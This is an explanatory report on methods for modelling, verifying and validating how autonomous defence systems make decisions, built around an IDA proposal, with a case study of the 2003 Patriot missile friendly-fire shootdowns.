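# Models of how autonomous systems decide: obtaining, verifying, validating and accrediting them for defence testing

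## Why testers want a model of how a system decides

For defence testers, an autonomous system is a machine that makes decisions from information about its surroundings while it carries out a task. "Decision" here means selecting among alternatives and doesn't imply awareness. Before armed forces field such a machine, testers have to tell commanders how it will behave, including in situations nobody has tested. They infer this from how it behaved in the situations they did test, so their predictions are only as reliable as their understanding of what drives the machine's choices.

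A decision model describes which information drives a system's decisions and how, so that testers can predict its behaviour. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) argued that testers need such a model and proposed that they obtain, verify, validate and accredit one (OVVA for short). They wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit corporation that runs federally funded research centres for the US government. Their report is a roadmap rather than a record of trials, so it argues for decision models from principle, with illustrative examples.

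### What testers do between test points

American weapons go through two main kinds of testing, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Contractors and the government both carry out developmental testing, which gives feedback on a design before initial production or deployment. The government carries out operational testing to find out whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions before full-rate production. The official definition, in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), adds that operational testing should take place under combat conditions with typical military users. Some events serve both purposes, and officials call these integrated testing.

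Test points are scarce in either kind. Initial operational testing has traditionally relied on the few units from a programme's first, low-rate production run. There is also pressure to reduce scrutiny. GAO notes that the Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts at the operational test office in May 2025 and called for less test oversight that November.

Testers usually start from the jobs the system is for, pick outcomes to measure, list the conditions likely to change those outcomes, and choose a limited set of combinations to try. Analysts then generalise from the results to the combinations that weren't tried. If a sensor finds trucks on 90% of runs at two kilometres and on 70% at four, an analyst will estimate a figure between the two for three kilometres, with a margin of error. The analyst is assuming that detection changes smoothly with distance, and that distance caused the difference.

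For an aircraft, physics supports both assumptions. Aerodynamic theory predicts the edges of the flight envelope, the limits of speed, altitude and load within which the aircraft flies safely. Test pilots fly points near those edges, and engineers infer that the aircraft is safe inside them and will fail beyond them, so nobody has to fly every point up to a crash. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from measurement, such as an imprecise instrument, a badly flown run or an unrecorded factor. The theory also carries over from one aircraft to the next.

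Nothing guarantees the same for decisions. What Porter and colleagues call the "physics of decision making" can differ completely between two systems, and it is risky to expect a machine to show human common sense. They give the example of a self-driving car. In many places the ground rises at the edge of the road, because of a kerb or a bank. A car trained and tested only in such places may learn to react to the rise, and in every test it will appear to detect the road's edge competently. A car that had learned this would drive off a road beside a cliff, where the ground does not rise at the edge.

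The hypothetical car processed the cliff road in the same way as every other road. The testers were wrong about why it had behaved well, and no confidence interval computed from the kerbed roads could have revealed their mistake, because such an interval measures the scatter in the results and does not test what caused them.

Testers often call a sudden change like this a discontinuity, and they look for places where performance turns from good to bad. Porter and colleagues argue that they should instead look for places where their predictions turn from right to wrong. Unexpectedly good performance damages confidence in the other predictions as much as unexpectedly bad performance does. Predictable failures are easier to manage, since a commander who knows that a car fails near cliffs can keep it away from them.

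The IDA researchers would agree that a curve through the test results is already a model, because on their account anyone who generalises is asserting some model, even if it is only a habit of thought. They would not conclude, as a sceptic might, that testers have had what they need all along, because the model may not include the right causes.

Testers sometimes understand how a system decides well enough to predict its behaviour without trials. They know what makes a pressure-operated landmine explode, so they can infer that it will not tell a valid target from an invalid one. An earlier IDA paper, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), treats anti-lock brakes as a similarly easy case because the system compares one well-understood sensor reading with a threshold. A sentry robot that shoots enemies who come too close has much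 the same task as the mine. But until testers know what it treats as an enemy and how it judges distance, they have little basis for predicting what it will do in fog or in front of a surrendering soldier.

According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), black-box components, whose inner workings testers cannot read, "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios".

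### Why more testing does not close the gap

Without inference, a test team would have to run every combination of the factors that might matter. Ten factors (light, rain, terrain, type of target, jamming and so on) with four levels each make 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one run a minute, day and night, running each once would take about two years, and an eleventh four-level factor would make that eight. Sparrow and colleagues also count the contents of the machine's memory, the context of the mission and the available courses of action as part of what varies, and they conclude that any attempt to enumerate the possible states will fail.

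Testers of conventional equipment avoid trying every combination by using design of experiments, a body of statistical methods for picking a small set of combinations from which analysts can estimate each factor's effect. The set can be small because analysts assume that most interactions between factors are negligible. If every factor acts on the outcome separately, ten four-level factors leave only 31 quantities to estimate: one overall average and three differences for each factor. If each pair of factors can also interact, there are 405 more. If all ten can interact in any way, the total is 1,048,576, as many as there are combinations. Aircraft testers can use their knowledge of physics to decide which interactions are safe to leave out. Testers of autonomous systems usually lack that kind of knowledge, and Sparrow and colleagues judge the behaviour of such systems too complex and nonlinear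 for these designs to guarantee adequate coverage.

The other escape is to sample situations at random and count failures. Say the team wants to claim a success rate of at least 99%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 99% or lower, the chance of n successes in a row would be at most 0.99ⁿ. The team needs a run long enough to push that chance down to 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

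It therefore needs 299 independent trials with no failures, or 473 with one failure. Running the same software 299 times through one scenario does not count, because those trials are not independent samples of the conditions the system will meet.

Higher standards require many more trials. A 99.9% claim takes 2,995 trials without a failure. For weapons containing explosives or propellants, Sparrow and colleagues report that analysts typically have to show that the chance of catastrophic failure is below one in a million or one in ten million. By the same formula, that would take about three million or thirty million trials without a failure, so the safety community relies on analysis and assembled evidence for such limits.

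Even 299 trials without a failure support a claim only about the mix of conditions from which the testers drew them. Suppose the car fails on every road with a drop at its edge, and one test road in 200 has such a drop. The chance that 299 random trials contain no failure is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%. If that happens, the team will report a success rate of at least 99%, which is true for its own mix of roads, where the actual rate is 99.5%. But in a mountain province where one road in five has a drop, the car will succeed on at most 80% of roads.

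The sample came from the wrong distribution, although the statistics contained no errors. Sparrow and colleagues reject sampling as a solution because the right distribution for autonomous systems is likely to be unknown, even before an enemy starts choosing the conditions. A tester who knew that the car reacts to rising ground would have needed only one trial beside a drop to confirm the danger.

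### Three kinds of decision

To model a machine's decisions, testers first have to establish which decisions it makes. Porter and colleagues take their scheme from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in 1972 described problem-solving as movement through a space of possible states. The solver has a goal, forms a picture of the present state, and selects a procedure that should bring the goal closer. Each step corresponds to a kind of decision:

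- Setting goals, including sub-goals and constraints on how to reach them, which the IDA researchers call executive autonomy. These are "should" decisions, such as that the vehicle should turn left at the next street, or should avoid hitting pedestrians.
- Defining the current situation, or perceptual autonomy. These are "is" decisions, such as whether the person ahead is looking at the vehicle.
- Choosing the next action, or procedural autonomy. An autopilot that adjusts the controls to hold its altitude does this and little else.

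The scheme applies to individual tasks rather than whole machines. In the IDA example, a person orders a machine to clear a minefield, which involves picking a path to clear, identifying which objects are mines, and disarming them. Its owners might leave the first two tasks to the machine but decide themselves whether to remove a mine, perhaps because the machine cannot judge the risk of collateral damage. A tester would learn almost nothing from the label "partially autonomous", but could plan around knowing that the machine identifies mines itself and leaves the decision to remove them to people.

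The kind of decision also changes what testers measure. If a machine only chooses actions towards a goal that somebody else has set, familiar measures such as the probability of a hit are usually enough. If it interprets the situation, testers need a record of what was really there to compare with its interpretation. If it sets its own goals, they must judge whether those goals served the mission. The list is not ranked by danger, since a machine that sets no goals can still mistake an ambulance for a tank.

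If the mine-clearing machine drives over a mine, it may have classified the mine as a rock, or classified it correctly but planned a bad path. Its detector may also have failed, in which case its decision-making was not at fault. Testers would see the same explosion in every case. Sparrow and colleagues therefore hold that measures of mission success cannot by themselves establish that a system's decision-making is dependable; testers also need to examine the steps in the sequence. A usable decision model has to cover each kind of decision the machine makes, or come with a statement of which kinds it leaves out.

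### Three things called "model"

The word causes trouble in this field, because engineers use it for three different objects that may all be present in one test.

One meaning of "model" is the trained component inside the system, which the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation ... of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2024), a manual for operational testers, calls the "AI model". Programmers write the decision logic of conventional software by hand, whereas an AI model's logic comes from patterns in its training data. The manual concentrates on supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). It leaves out reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it doesn't cover some of the systems that are hardest to predict.

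A behavioural simulation is also a model, but of the environment. The system's real decision software runs in it, while the roads, weather and targets are artificial. Testers can cover far more situations this way than on a range, but they still observe only how the system behaves in the situations they run, and they still need a reason to believe anything about the others.

The decision model supplies that reason. In the case of the car, the AI model is the network that turns camera images into steering, and the simulation is the artificial road. The decision model could be a single sentence, such as "the car treats a rise in the ground as the edge of the road". Part of its value is that it is much cruder than the network, so a tester can apply it to many kinds of road without running anything. Porter and colleagues ask only that it be adequate for its purpose. A tester extrapolating from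 results may need more detail than a soldier deciding whether to switch the machine on.

Testers still need a decision model even when they have access to the software. They can read every line of a system built from thousands of hand-written rules, but may still be unable to work out from reading alone how it will behave in every situation.

The simulation and the decision model also depend on each other. No simulation reproduces everything, so its builders must include whatever affects the system's choices. The car, for example, would have passed its tests in a simulated world without cliffs. When the system is a black box, the builders do not yet know what affects its choices, which is why they wanted a decision model.

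### Verification, validation and accreditation

Defence organisations already have rules for deciding when to trust a model. The governing US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), covers any "physical, mathematical, or otherwise logical representation" of a system or process, which includes a decision model.

Under the policy, verification means determining that a model accurately represents its developer's conceptual description and specifications. Validation means determining how accurately the model represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose. Tolk (2010), in *Using the C4ISR Architecture Framework as a Tool to Facilitate VV&A*, describes validation as checking whether the right thing has been modelled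 and verification as checking whether it has been coded correctly.

A model's accuracy can only be judged against its intended use. A decision model good enough to choose next month's test points may be far too rough to support a decision to field the weapon. The policy requires a detailed statement of the problems the user wants to address, how the user will apply the model, and what kind of output it will produce.

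Porter and colleagues use "verify" and "validate" differently. They verify a decision model by checking that it adequately explains the system's behaviour, and validate it by checking that it still does so in realistic conditions. Both checks compare the model with the real system, so both count as validation under the official definitions.

The difference is easier to see if the car's decision model is written as a small program that predicts where the car will steer. Verification in the official sense means checking that the program correctly implements the rule about rising ground, which doesn't require the car. Verification in IDA's sense means running the car's actual software on simulated or real roads to see whether it steers as the program predicts. IDA's validation repeats this comparison under the conditions the car will meet in service.

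The shift may have happened because a simulation normally starts from a specification, against which testers can check the code, while a decision model often has to be inferred from the behaviour of a finished machine. The official check is still needed whenever the decision model is turned into software or equations, since a coding mistake can make a correct account of the car give wrong predictions. A claim that a decision model is "verified" may therefore mean that its code matches its description or that its predictions match the machine's behaviour, and only the second is evidence of what the machine will do.

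## The 2020 proposal by the Institute for Defense Analyses

OVVA grew out of about a year of briefings to defence officials. In *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019) compared trusting a machine with trusting a soldier. People have a general way of walking by age 18, so an officer can expect a recruit who walks on asphalt to manage sand and snow as well, but expecting the same of a machine requires evidence.

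In February 2020 two of those researchers, Wojton and Porter, spoke to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, which was studying unintended behaviour in autonomous systems. Their *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (2020) recommended OVVA and set it out in diagrams. The *Trustworthy Autonomy* report followed in May and gave the argument for OVVA.

That report was Part I. Porter and colleagues promised a Part II on test efficiency, simulation and infrastructure, along with a series of technical papers detailed enough for working testers. Part II does not seem to have come out. IDA's Test Science Research Document Library, a public catalogue with entries up to 2024, lists only Part I, although IDA may have released Part II elsewhere or only inside government. Several later papers in the catalogue cover some of the promised topics. They include a 2020 review of sequential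 analysis (using the results so far to decide how much more to test), a 2021 list of goals for testing AI, and a 2024 paper on validating chains of linked models. None of the catalogue's summaries describes anyone applying all of OVVA to a real system.

### Obtaining a model from the design or from data

How testers obtain a decision model depends on how the designers built the system. Porter and colleagues place systems on two scales. One runs from symbolic processing, whose steps have meanings a person can read, to sub-symbolic processing, such as the activations in a neural network. The other runs from modular systems, whose parts pass intermediate results to one another, to monolithic systems, which turn inputs into outputs in a single mapping. Symbolic systems tend to be modular, while sub-symbolic systems tend to be monolithic. Wojton and Porter's slides give two examples: ACT-R, a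 software architecture psychologists built to imitate human thinking, and OpenAI Five, a neural network that learned to play the video game Dota 2.

With a symbolic, modular system, testers can read the model from the design documents and code. If a mine-clearing machine has a rule to stop when its metal detector passes a threshold and its camera finds disturbed soil, testers know without running a trial that both metal and disturbed soil affect its decision. The IDA researchers doubt that reading the design will often be enough, because designers usually get better performance by including at least some sub-symbolic processing.

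With a neural network, testers have to work from data. They vary the inputs systematically, record the outputs and infer what the network responds to. The IDA researchers call this model induction, a term from the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In one version, salience mapping, testers score each part of an image by how much it influenced the result.

*What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019), also by an IDA researcher, gives a real case. PilotNet, a network from the chip company NVIDIA, steers a car directly from camera images. Salience mapping showed that it makes almost no use of the road surface and relies on features that indicate what is not road. A tester who had only watched the car keep to its lane might well have guessed the opposite. But a salience map shows only where the influential pixels are. It gives testers a hypothesis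 about PilotNet, and they would still have to find out what the network does where the usual features are missing.

Wojton and Porter recommend running the experiments in stages. Testers screen many factors to find the few that matter, then look for interactions among those, then for more complicated effects, and finally try the resulting model on new cases. If screening cut ten four-level factors to three, the number of combinations would fall from 1,048,576 to 64. However, testers may drop a factor that matters only in combination with another, because it can seem unimportant during screening.

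Model induction also needs a great many realistic inputs, and developers already want the same data for training the network and for measuring its performance. Porter and colleagues did not know whether testers could reuse training data, and they expected that doing so would at least mean a huge relabelling effort. For a system that only labels images, recordings from real missions work well, as long as they come from the same kind of sensor. (Networks can be sensitive to differences in data format or resolution.)

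Recordings are much less useful for testing a machine that can move. A drone that cannot make out an object may fly round it for a better angle or point another sensor at it. A recording cannot supply the new view, so testers never see that part of the drone's decision-making. They need an environment that responds to what the drone does, either a behavioural simulation or the real world.

### Checking a chain of modules

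Designers can also combine the two styles by using neural networks for individual modules and having the modules exchange results that people can read. Testers then learn from the design which information goes where, and use data to check that each module works correctly.

Porter and colleagues illustrate this hybrid route with an imaginary vision system that recognises man-made objects from any angle. It has five modules in a row:

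1. A neural network takes in the colour values of the pixels and puts out the endpoints of edges.
2. The next module joins the edges into vertices, or corners.
3. Another builds shapes from the vertices.
4. Another works out which shapes belong to the same object.
5. The last identifies the object from the arrangement of its shapes.

A separate module estimates how far away the object is.

Testers may never learn how the network in the first module finds edges, but they can still infer a good deal about the whole system because everything later in the chain depends on those edges. Two trucks that differ only in their paint should get the same label if the network finds the same edges in both. A camouflage net that breaks up a truck's outline should make the truck harder to identify, however distinctive its colour is. Testers can make these predictions about untried situations from the diagram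 alone.

The readable connections also make testing cheaper. To test the shape builder, a team can generate thousands of sets of vertices with known answers and feed them in without a camera or a truck. In ordinary compositional verification, the team would test every module this way and assume that the system works if its modules do. The IDA researchers think this assumption is unsafe for decision-making systems, whose modules may feed results back to earlier ones, behave randomly, or produce effects together that none produces alone.

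The institute proposes "cascading compositional verification" instead. Once each module passes on its own, testers join the modules into longer and longer chains, working from both ends. Starting from the first module, they feed real images to modules 1 and 2, then to modules 1 through 3, and so on. Starting from the last, they feed synthetic shapes to modules 4 and 5, then synthetic vertices to modules 3 through 5, and so on back to the camera. Five modules require 12 set-ups: the five single modules, three partial chains from each end, and the complete system.

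Suppose the complete system fails to recognise a truck behind a fence. If modules 3 to 5 recognise trucks from synthetic vertices, but modules 1 and 2 produce the wrong vertices from the real image, the fault is probably in the first two modules, where the network may be joining the truck's edges to the fence's. The shape builder passed its own tests because the synthetic data contained no fences.

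In an invented example, each of five modules is right 98% of the time when tested on clean inputs. If errors are independent and no module can recover from an earlier mistake, these rates imply that the whole chain will be right 0.98⁵ of the time, or about 90%. But in use, modules 2 to 5 receive messier results from the modules before them. If each is right only 90% of the time on those, the figure for the chain drops to 0.98 × 0.9⁴, or about 64%, and testing the modules one at a time would not have revealed the drop.

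Wojton and Porter suggest using Bayesian networks (diagrams that attach probabilities to the links between variables) to carry the uncertainty from each module to the next. Porter and colleagues wrote that IDA's statisticians had a method that could support this, but left the details to a later paper. The wider problem of verifying and validating linked models, in which the outputs of one simulation feed the next, was still open in 2024, when IDA published a paper on it. The paper's summary in the Test Science Research Document Library calls the process "poorly understood".

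### Rejecting a bad strategy early

A decision model can accurately describe a machine that decides badly, and checking the model's accuracy takes a lot of simulation and live testing. Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to first check whether the strategy the model describes could work at all. Showing that something will obviously fail takes much less evidence than showing that it meets a high standard.

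The proposal's example is a car that finds the edge of the road by looking for painted lines. An expert can see without a simulation that it will fail on dirt and gravel roads. If the armed forces want to drive it on such roads, the developer should redesign it before anyone pays to validate the model.

Less obvious cases may call for a simulation that takes few resources to run. Tate describes one tool for this, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. It fits a statistical surface to simulation results and identifies regions where performance changes steeply, so that testers can sample more heavily there. The IDA report recommends the tool for rule-based systems and predicts that neural networks will need other techniques.

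The design also affects what an analyst should look for. Hand-written rules tend to fail by covering too few situations, partly because human experts cannot report everything that goes into their decisions. Neural networks often fail because their training data were unrepresentative or their training task was easier than the real one. For example, vision systems that learn from still, two-dimensional images often cannot recognise an object from a new angle, a problem that systems trained on moving three-dimensional scenes don't have. An analyst can therefore ask whether the training task was as hard as the operational one before knowing anything about what the network learned.

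Porter and colleagues also suggest comparing the machine's decision model with one that has a good record. They acknowledge that no AI system had such a record in 2020, so they propose living organisms, particularly people, as the standard. This comparison is probably the weakest part of the early evaluation. A car that had learned to react to kerbs would have seemed to drive like a person on any road with kerbs. The comparison is useful only if the machine also processes information in a similar way, and testers would have to establish that first.

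The early evaluation also relies on a decision model that nobody has checked yet. If testers wrongly conclude that a car follows painted lines, they may send a sound design back to the developers. One drive along an unpainted road would be an easy precaution. The IDA researchers expect developers to obtain and evaluate models over many rounds, and they accept that testers will find some bad strategies only in later tests.

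### Predicting, testing and revising

If the strategy looks workable, testers start checking the model by generating its predictions for a set of conditions, then running the machine's real decision software through the same conditions in a behavioural simulation. Satisfactory results support a limited safety release, which permits restricted live trials. The car, for example, might be limited to low speeds on a closed course.

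In the live trials, testers compare the car's behaviour with both the decision model's predictions and the simulation results, allowing some margin for disagreement (Wojton and Porter use ten percentage points as an example). If the decision model fails, it may include the wrong information or be too simple. Testers revise it and repeat the process, moving to riskier and more realistic conditions as their confidence grows. Porter and colleagues expect early versions to fail and tell programmes to plan for it.

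Of the three methods, the decision model is the cheapest and crudest, and live trials are the most expensive. The more expensive methods serve as checks on the cheaper ones.

A prediction can fail because the car's lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) broke down, which is not evidence against the decision model. If the car misread the edge of the road and then steered sensibly for the road it had perceived, testers need to revise only the part of the model that covers perception. To tell these cases apart, they need records of the sensor data, how the car interpreted it, what goal it was pursuing and which action it selected. IDA calls the equipment that collects these records "cognitive instrumentation", and the Department of Defense included it among the recommended test methods in its 2025 guidebook.

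The loop also fits badly with how the Pentagon plans tests. Programmes often design large test events years ahead, but in the loop each result affects what is worth testing next. Porter and colleagues recommend sequential designs, which let testers choose test points as they go. Industry has used such designs for decades, but the researchers say that adapting them to autonomous systems raises unsolved problems, such as how to screen categorical factors such as terrain type.

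### Test points that separate rival models

No number of successful trials can prove a decision model, because another model may predict the same successes. Testers learn more from trials for which plausible models predict different outcomes. Wojton and Porter show this with the car at the edge of the road. They plot its chance of avoiding the edge first against the visual contrast there, and then against how far the ground rises. On kerbed roads, contrast and rise occur together, so either could appear to explain the car's success.

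Take two rival decision models. In one, the car detects the road surface by how it looks. In the other, it detects rising ground. The percentages below are illustrative and do not come from any trial. Suppose that at a cliff edge the surface model predicts a 95% chance of detection and the rising-ground model predicts 10%. If the car misses the edge, the surface model gave that result a 5% chance and the rising-ground model gave it 90%:

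0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18

One miss therefore favours the rising-ground model by 18 to 1. On an ordinary kerbed road, where the models might predict detection rates of 95% and 96%, one detection favours the rising-ground model by only 1.01 to 1.

| Test road | Surface model predicts | Rising-ground model predicts | One miss favours | One detection favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kerb | 95% | 96% | Surface, 1.25 to 1 | Rising ground, 1.01 to 1 |
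| Cliff edge | 95% | 10% | Rising ground, 18 to 1 | Surface, 9.5 to 1 |
| Kerb under dust the colour of the road | 20% | 96% | Surface, 20 to 1 | Rising ground, 4.8 to 1 |

Ordinary roads could settle the matter eventually, but it would take a very long time. If the rising-ground model is true, each run past an ordinary kerb adds, on average, this much to the logarithm of the odds in its favour:

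0.96 × ln(0.96 ÷ 0.95) + 0.04 × ln(0.04 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.0011

The natural logarithm of 18 is about 2.89, so the team would need roughly 2,600 runs to get as much evidence as one miss at a cliff provides.

Testing at the dusty kerb distinguishes the models about as well and is much safer, because the worst outcome is a scraped wheel. A team that knows which two models it wants to compare can often find a test like this.

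The final odds depend on the team's starting odds as well as the 18 to 1. If a team first thought the surface model was 20 times more likely, one miss would bring it to about even odds. A second miss at a different cliff would bring the odds to about 16 to 1 in favour of rising ground. A second miss at the same cliff would shift the odds less, because the same glare or dirty sensor might have caused both misses.

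The ratio compares only the models that somebody has thought of, and both could be wrong. The car might be reacting to the shadow a kerb casts, which would also explain a miss at a cliff. The team would need another test, perhaps with a kerb on an overcast day, to tell whether the car reacts to shadows or to rising ground. Porter and colleagues mention formal ways of choosing such tests, including designs based on Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, but leave the question of which works best to a technical paper.

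### Validating a simulation without knowing what matters

The loop is hard to start with a black box because testers don't yet know what the simulation has to include. Porter and colleagues call this a catch-22, because testers could find out by testing the real machine but need a simulation to show that it is safe to test.

Wojton and Porter give the example of a machine whose judgement of a threat depends on the angle of a gun barrel. A simulation might reproduce the physics of the machine's sensors perfectly but give every gun the same angle. The results would then not show how the machine responds to different angles, and comparing the simulated sensors with real ones would not reveal the problem.

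One solution is to simulate every feature of a test range, whether or not anyone knows it to be relevant. Some teams have done this by scanning entire ranges with lidar. This takes a lot of work, may make the simulation run slower than real time, and covers only the features of that range. Live testing from the start would avoid the problem, but it costs too much, and the armed forces can't send out fleets of prototypes to learn on public roads as car companies do.

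The IDA researchers settle for alternating between simulation and live trials in small steps. A rough simulation supports a low-risk trial, the trial exposes something the simulation lacked, and the builders add it. This is sensible, but it works only if the trial varies the missing factor. For example, if the simulation omits barrel angle and every gun on the range points the same way, the live results will agree with the simulation and both will be misleading. Testers who can read the design documents are better off, because if these show that a module measures barrel angles, the builders know to vary them from the beginning. This is a good argument for modular systems.

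Porter and colleagues suggest a process modelled on the training of doctors for machines that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. The armed forces would certify the least risky skill and field the machine under supervision, while it records what it would have done with the riskier skills. Testers could compare those records with the decision model's predictions. But when the machine only records that it would have fired, no shot changes the situation, so the records would leave out the decisions that would have followed, much as recorded data do for the drone.

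### Developers who refuse access

None of this works well if testers cannot examine how a system works internally. The programmes that Porter and colleagues had encountered refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions or to let testers instrument them, in order to protect their algorithms. Testers can therefore be unable to see how a system decides even when its developer can see this fully. The IDA researchers do not name the programmes or say how many there were, so it is hard to know how common the problem was.

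If access is refused, testers cannot read the design and will find it much harder to work from data, but they can still watch the machine from outside. For example, they could drive a car past a dusty kerb without seeing its code. However, they would have to guess at the rival models without help, and after a surprising result they could not easily tell whether a model was wrong or a sensor was faulty.

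Porter and colleagues want the Department of Defense to own rights to the decision software and the data it produces. They acknowledge that this is against developers' interests and that the department has lost such disputes before, but they don't say how it could win this time. Wojton and Porter more practically suggest writing instrumentation and data collection into a system's formal requirements, so that the developer knows about them from the outset.

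According to the IDA report, the only alternatives to a decision model are testing everything, which is impossible, and accepting unknown risks, which would get soldiers killed. This claim is probably too strong, since a separate monitor that overrides unsafe actions can provide some assurance without explaining the system's decisions.

### The missing account of accreditation

Porter and colleagues say very little about accreditation, the last step in OVVA's name. They do not specify who should accredit a decision model, what evidence that person should see or how accurate the model has to be. They leave each user to decide the acceptable level of error, depending on the purpose and the risk.

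The IDA researchers object to giving a model a single pass or fail, because that would not help testers improve it. They prefer to estimate how well it works under each set of conditions. Official accreditation is a decision to accept a model or not, but it is compatible with this approach if the decision is narrow enough. An official could accept the car's decision model for planning tests on kerbed roads but not for planning a convoy through the mountains. The official would still need acceptance criteria, which the researchers don't provide.

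An accredited decision model may also stop being valid. Wojton and Porter point out that a machine that learns in service keeps changing, so somebody would have to keep recertifying it. In 2020 they thought such machines were a long way off, but they sketched a scheme based on the three levels of military maintenance. Troops in the field would quickly check that critical decisions were still within acceptable limits, specialists would examine and recertify particular components, and fleet-wide upgrades would go through formal testing.

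## The Patriot missile's classification rules in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, a US Army battery using the Patriot surface-to-air missile system shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait as it returned from a mission, killing both crew members. The system's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions.

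Patriot's computer followed rules that people had written and could read, so nobody had to interpret a neural network. The soldiers and commanders who relied on the system still had the wrong idea of what it would do. The case predates OVVA by 17 years but is relevant to its first steps, which are obtaining a decision model and checking early whether the strategy the model describes could work.

Most of the public record comes from two inquiries. The Royal Air Force (RAF) held a board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance throughout the war and released a summary of its classified report. Neither summary gives the numerical thresholds in the rules,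 so outsiders can reconstruct only the rules' logic.

### From radar track to launch

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them and shows them to the crew as symbols. The computer classified an object as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it replied to an electronic challenge. According to the Ministry of Defence, the criteria were very broad because they reflected the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base.

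The electronic challenge is part of identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ground station sends a signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. All coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted form, Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado did not reply. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's system.

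The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. The board also listed the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but did not explain how the codes would have helped if the Tornado's IFF had no power.

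The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when they saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. According to the board, they had about a minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than 10 seconds. Hawley is an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, but he mentions the figure only in passing. The board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure is probably better. The difference matters because the crew might have had time to ask another unit about the track in a minute, but could have done little except trust the symbol in ten seconds.

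The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. It is not entirely clear how much the launch depended on the crew. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise a launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile, while Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, implies that the system was in automatic mode.

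### What the users believed

Patriot's users believed that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles, according to Hawley, and the Army taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In effect, their model of the system was that if it showed an anti-radiation missile, one was coming. The programmed rule was closer to showing one whenever an object moved like any of the world's anti-radiation missiles and did not reply to IFF.

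A real missile is likely to meet broad criteria, but other objects can meet them too. An aircraft descending towards a base near a battery can move like a missile for a while, and if its IFF is broken it will not reply. A crew who knew the criteria would have had a reason to doubt a missile symbol and something specific to check, such as whether friendly aircraft were landing nearby.

The traffic gave them further reason for doubt. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. Suppose Patriot had classified all nine missiles correctly and had mistaken only one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile:

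41,000 ÷ 4,500 ≈ 9

The screens would have shown about as many false missiles as real ones, even though the computer classified 99.98% of friendly flights correctly. The actual record was worse for anti-radiation missiles. By Hawley's count, US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and the only one against a supposed anti-radiation missile was the engagement of the Tornado.

The classification also determined what the crew could shoot at. In this war, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriots were firing at aircraft at all, when almost everything in the air was American or British. An order not to fire at aircraft would not have protected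 the Tornado, because the crew did not think it was an aircraft. Coyle also said that a system unable to tell aircraft from missiles needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. Such rules would have helped, but commanders would first have had to accept that Patriot could confuse the two.

McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, studied the loss of the Tornado with a method that traces most accidents to a mismatch between a controller's model of a process and the process itself. The loss involved two such mismatches. The computer misclassified the Tornado, and the crew's mistaken beliefs about the computer made that error hard for them to notice.

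### The second aircraft

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. Units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only that they should prepare. But in automatic mode, the first available launcher would fire at the track as soon as it was ready. The launcher fired, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot.

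The tactical director either did not know how the two settings worked together or forgot under pressure. Predicting that the order would cause a launch did not require reading any code, but someone had to combine two simple rules: standby prevents firing, and automatic mode fires without operator approval.

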